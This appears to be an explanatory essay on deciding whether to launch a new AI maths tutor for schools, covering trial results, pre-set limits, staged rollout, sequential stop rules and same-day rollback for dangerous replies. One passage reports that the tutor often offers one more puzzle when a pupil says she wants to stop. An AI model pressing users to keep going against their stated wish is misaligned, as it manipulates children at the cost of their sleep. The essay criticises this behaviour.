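A product manager could make a good case for launching. Pupils learned more, practised more and liked the tutor better, and the questionnaire didn't show a clear decline. Only three more pupils in every hundred practised late. Without the limits set in September, the company would probably accept this argument, because every part of it is true.

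Under the procedure, the new tutor doesn't launch in its present form. Late practice is clearly up, and the best estimate is above the limit. The questionnaire result is inconclusive, and a larger trial to settle it would be expensive. If the true drop is 1.2 points, the company would need about 300 classes per version to show that the drop is within the 2-point margin.

The teachers who objected noticed that when a pupil writes that she wants to stop, the new tutor often offers her one more puzzle, which could explain the late practice. A simpler solution is to remove that behaviour, keep the livelier explanations and run the trial again. The company has to measure learning again too, because some of the 5-point gain may have come from the extra puzzles. If most of the gain disappears, the company will have learned that pupils were improving at maths by losing sleep, and it can ask parents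 and teachers whether any version of that trade-off is acceptable.

If the revised tutor passes, the company releases it to schools that together have 1,000 of its 20,000 pupils for four weeks, then to a quarter of all schools for half a term, and then to the rest. The head of pupil welfare makes the decision. The product director can appeal to the board, which has to give its reasons in writing.

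The stop rule has two parts. For the first, the company compares late practice each week between schools using the new tutor and schools still using the old one. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Checking ten times, with the usual 5% standard each time, gives about a 19% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each check so that the total risk stays at 5%. The company could accept a higher risk than that, because a needless pause of a few weeks is less harmful than missing a problem that makes pupils lose sleep.

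The second part covers harms too rare to measure statistically. If the tutor is confirmed to have given a dangerous reply to a distressed child even once, the company switches every school back to the old version the same day. Even if none of the first 1,000 pupils receives such a reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 pupils across all the schools. Teachers and parents therefore need a simple way to report problems after the full release, and someone at the company has to read every report within a day.
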